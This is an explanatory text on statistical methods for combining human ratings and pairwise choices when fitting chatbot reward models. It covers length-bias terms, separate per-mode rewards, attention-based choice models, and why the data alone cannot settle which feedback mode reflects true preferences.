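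Two datasets can sometimes be combined even when a test finds a significant conflict between them. The conflict may involve only one or two features, and the model can let the weights on those features differ between datasets while sharing the rest. SurveyEngine's *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo*, a software guide, is stricter than necessary when it states that a significant test means the datasets cannot be combined.

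### Repeated answers as an independent measure of noise

In the likelihood-ratio test, the fitted β and σ can still hide part of a conflict, but repeated answers give a separate estimate of the noise. Suppose raters grade 200 items twice, and the differences between their two grades give σ = 0.8, while the joint model fits the same raters' grades with σ = 1.1. The joint model's variance is larger by 1.21 − 0.64 = 0.57, which random error can't explain. The square root of that, about 0.75 points, is the typical error in the ratings predicted from the shared reward. That error could come from a conflict with the choices or from a reward model too simple to represent what people value.

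The repeats must come from the same people, because differences in taste would count as noise and hide the excess.

Schmidt and Hey repeated choices across separate sessions, while Loomes and Pogrebna repeated them within one sitting. Several hundred repetitions would give a precise curve for each bet, but Loomes and Pogrebna judged that people could answer only 200 to 300 questions before the quality of their answers suffered. They therefore asked each question four times, with other questions in between. Four repetitions are too few to draw one person's curve precisely, but they are enough to locate the sum of money at which the person switches, because the person's choices at sums on either side also provide evidence.

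Developers could use this design on a sample of chatbot answers. They would pick a few reference answers with well-established ratings, then ask people several times whether a new answer is better or worse than each. The new answer would get the rating of the reference answer that people find equally good, so its rating would be based only on choices. This rating is on the same scale as people's direct ratings, so any difference between them comes from how people were asked.

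### Training on one mode and predicting the other

A developer can also train one reward model on ratings and another on choices, then test both on choices held back from training. The rating-trained model will usually do worse, but this may be only because the ratings are noisier or fewer. The developer can check by adding more ratings. Random error in the training data matters less as the data grow, so if noise or scarcity explains the gap, the model's accuracy should climb towards that of the choice-trained model. If it levels off well below, the ratings probably reflect a different ranking from the choices.

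Asking people the same questions twice indicates how accurately a model could predict their choices. If people make the same choice 80% of the time, no model can predict more than about 89% of choices. A choice-trained model at 85% is then close to the limit, while a rating-trained model that stays at 75% is failing to predict some choices that people make consistently.

The developer should also test both models on held-back ratings. If each model better predicts the type of feedback it was trained on, neither is simply the weaker model. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment with best-of-64 answers, though the differences were small. Two neural networks trained on identical data also disagree somewhat, so the developer needs to compare two models trained on the same type of feedback to know how much disagreement to expect from training alone.

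This is the most expensive check, but the rating-trained model's errors can help identify biases. For every pair where the model predicts the choice wrongly, the developer can record which answer was longer, more confident or shown first. If people choose the longer answer more often than the ratings predict, length is a candidate for a bias term.

### A bias on a named feature

Let z be an answer's length in hundreds of words. A joint model can let length influence each mode separately:

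P(A chosen over B) = s(β[(u_A − u_B) + c(z_A − z_B)]),

rating = u + r·z + b + random error.

Here c is the amount, beyond the reward u, that 100 extra words add to an answer's appeal in a comparison, and r is the amount they add to its rating. With these terms, u no longer has to account for people choosing long answers that they rate poorly. If A is 270 words longer than B, a difference of 0.5 points per 100 words between c and r accounts for the whole conflict of 1.35.

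One pair can't show that length is the cause, because any other feature that differs between A and B could explain the disagreement equally well. The developer needs many pairs in which length varies independently of quality. Suppose length differences have a standard deviation of 100 words, the items are close in quality, and people compare each pair once and rate each item once. With β = σ = 1, about 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between c and r. This approach is more practical than collecting 30 comparisons for every suspect pair, but it works only for features the developer thought to measure.

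Katoch and colleagues estimated a term of this kind for GPT-4's comparisons. An answer one standard deviation longer gained 0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268), enough to win 54% of comparisons against an equally good model's answer. They call this a bias towards length regardless of content. But they account only for the overall ability of the language model that wrote the answer, not the quality of each answer. If longer answers tended to be more complete, some of the 0.163 reflects a legitimate preference for completeness.

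In the rail study, Morikawa and colleagues had to decide which survey effects to treat as bias. They gave the survey its own constants for trains and buses, then dropped them when forecasting because they wanted to predict actual travel. They kept the survey's effect for high-grade trains, since records of past trips could not supply it, and forecast that more such trains would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%. The equations put both effects in a single term that covers survey biases and new services, so the researchers chose which to keep based on what they wanted to forecast.

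### A separate reward for each mode

When nobody knows which features cause the conflict, the model can give each item two rewards, one for choices and one for ratings, and assume that they are usually close:

u_ratings = u_choices + δ,

where δ varies from item to item with a mean of zero and a standard deviation τ. At τ = 0, the model reduces to one shared reward. As τ grows, the two modes share less and less, until the model amounts to two separate fits. The data can determine τ, so the developer doesn't have to choose between these extremes in advance.

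If τ = 0.5, the rating gap and the choice gap between two items typically differ by about 0.7. With this τ and β = σ = 1, the best estimates for A and B are a choice gap of 0.74 in A's favour and a rating gap of 0.45 in B's favour. The model predicts that people choose A 68% of the time and rate B 0.45 higher, close to the actual 70% and 0.5. The single-reward model gave the items almost equal rewards and fitted neither the choices nor the ratings.

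The term also fixes the overconfidence that a shared bias causes. However many ratings the developer collects, they can determine the choice reward only to within about τ, and the standard errors include that limit.

Estimating τ requires items with answers in both modes and some repeated ratings. With a single rating per item, a large δ looks the same as a large random error, because only their combined variance shows in the data. A single τ for all items also describes only the average disagreement. If choices and ratings agree on nearly every answer but conflict strongly on flattering ones, τ will be small and the model will still compromise between the two on the flattering answers.

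### Modelling how people produce an answer

Another approach describes the steps that lead from a person's judgment to the recorded answer. Xing does this for comparisons. People spend effort to notice differences between two answers, and some differences take more effort than others. Instead of one β for all comparisons, every pair gets its own:

log-odds of choosing A = η + β_pair·(u_A − u_B).

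Here β_pair is high when the difference is easy to see and close to zero when it is hidden, as with a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. The term η is a default tendency, such as picking the answer shown first, and it doesn't grow with the reward gap. Xing motivates this simplified equation with the economic theory of rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of a better decision against the effort of getting the information, but does not derive it from that theory.

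The equation explains the three-item example. People easily notice that B is better than C, so the 88% reflects a high β for that pair. The difference between A and C is twice as large but harder to see, so only 60% choose correctly. In a joint model with one β for all pairs, these choices would seem to conflict with accurate ratings, even though the raters and choosers care about the same things. A separate β for each pair would fix this without assuming any bias.

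Low attention also makes collecting extra comparisons inefficient. Xing proves a lower limit on the number of comparisons needed to tell which item is better. If the true gap is 1 and the developer accepts a 5% error rate, the limit is four at β = 1 and 325 at β = 0.1. Giving people more time or highlighting the relevant passages could therefore help more than hiring more annotators.

Comparisons alone can't determine the parameters. Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some choice of defaults fits the choice probabilities perfectly. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.4. An analyst who believes B is better by 3 can still fit this exactly by setting β_pair to 1 and the default η to 3.4. Xing suggests recording response times as additional evidence. In one dataset, 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars. They took 2.2 seconds on average when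 the bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for the choice itself. That is still very little per answer, and judging angles is far simpler than judging a chatbot's advice. A person who overlooks an error may also answer quickly because nothing seemed wrong.

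Online shops usually get ratings only for products that people bought. *Joint modelling of choice and rating data* (Webb and Hess, 2021) models the choice and the rating together for such data. One version allows buyers to choose a product other than the one they would rate highest. Chatbot developers face the same problem of missing ratings if they collect them only for the answer a user picked.

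Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, treat ratings of single attributes, such as aspects of a transport service, as noisy measurements of hidden attributes that influence the choice. In this model a rating measures one part of the reward, so an answer can get a high grade for accuracy and still lose a comparison because it is rude, without any contradiction. This approach requires ratings of several attributes, and it doesn't help when people's ratings of overall quality contradict their choices.

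### What no amount of data can settle

The length model shows where the data stop. Add k times the length to every reward, then subtract k from both c and r. Nothing the model predicts will change, because the appeal of each answer in a comparison is still u + c·z and its expected rating is still u + r·z + b. So the data determine only the difference c − r. For A and B, at least three explanations predict exactly the same answers:

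| Explanation | A's reward minus B's | Bias towards A in choices | Bias towards A in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only choices are biased | −0.50 | +1.35 | 0 |
| Only ratings are biased | +0.85 | 0 | −1.35 |
| Both are biased equally | +0.17 | +0.67 | −0.67 |

B is the better answer in the first row and A in the other two. A million more comparisons and ratings would make all the entries more precise without favouring any row. Learning two separate rewards has the same problem, because the developer still has to decide which one to optimise. Assuming that length has no value would let the data determine both c and r, but that is a judgment about what people ought to want from an answer.

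Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They show that any reward is compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. More observation can't help, because their observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Drawing on an earlier theorem, they add that whatever a robot does, the true reward could be one under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

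In the formula for comparisons, the probability s(β(u_A − u_B)) stays the same if β and all the rewards change sign. Someone who usually picks the answer they like more therefore produces the same choice data as someone with opposite tastes who usually picks the answer they like less. Developers exclude the second person by assuming that β is positive. Few people notice this assumption because it seems natural, but the choices cannot support it.

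One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Some absurd explanations are very short, given a description of the behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and just acts this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation.
- The person wants the opposite and always does the worst thing.

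A sensible explanation also has to state which habits are biases and which are tastes, so it is probably longer than one that doesn't. Reversing the sign of both its planner and its reward adds almost no length, so simplicity can't distinguish it from the reversed version either.

Critics have attacked the argument's claim that the sensible explanation must be longer than the shortest one. A sensible explanation may be complicated because people are complicated, and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The absurd explanations, which start from a description of the behaviour, would then be slightly longer. Critics also object that the argument would apply to physics. A law reading "these events happen, in this order" fits every observation, but physicists don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

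The comparison with physics has limits. A physicist who only wants to predict events doesn't need to know whether a regularity is a law or a starting condition, and a developer who only wants to predict choices doesn't need to separate taste from error. But the developer does need to separate them once a system acts on the reward, because the system has to correct people's errors without overriding their wishes. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes the assumptions we make about someone to predict them from those we make to work out and satisfy what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about program length is less secure than their argument that a person and their mirror image are ambiguous, because only the first depends on the programming language, as they concede.

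Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be inferred from observation. They don't consider this hopeless, because people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

Joint models already make most of the assumptions that the general argument requires. If a model assumes that β is positive, that ratings rise with the reward and that bias affects only length, the data leave one number per biased feature undetermined, instead of the whole reward. Judgment is still needed when choices and ratings agree, because if choosers and raters overvalue length by the same amount, c − r is zero and every test above passes.

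When the modes disagree, developers can decide which one defines the target in several ways. They can test both on questions with known answers to see which goes wrong, though people may err differently on matters of taste. They can also consider the intended use. As Katoch and colleagues note, a comparison can't show that both answers are bad, so a system that must refuse to give poor answers needs ratings or some other absolute judgment. Developers can also show people their own contradictory answers and ask which they stand by. The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview kept his choice of the safe bet after the experimenter explained the conflict, which is some evidence that his choices came closer to what he wanted. But that was one person, and asking people to reconsider is another feedback mode that may have its own biases.
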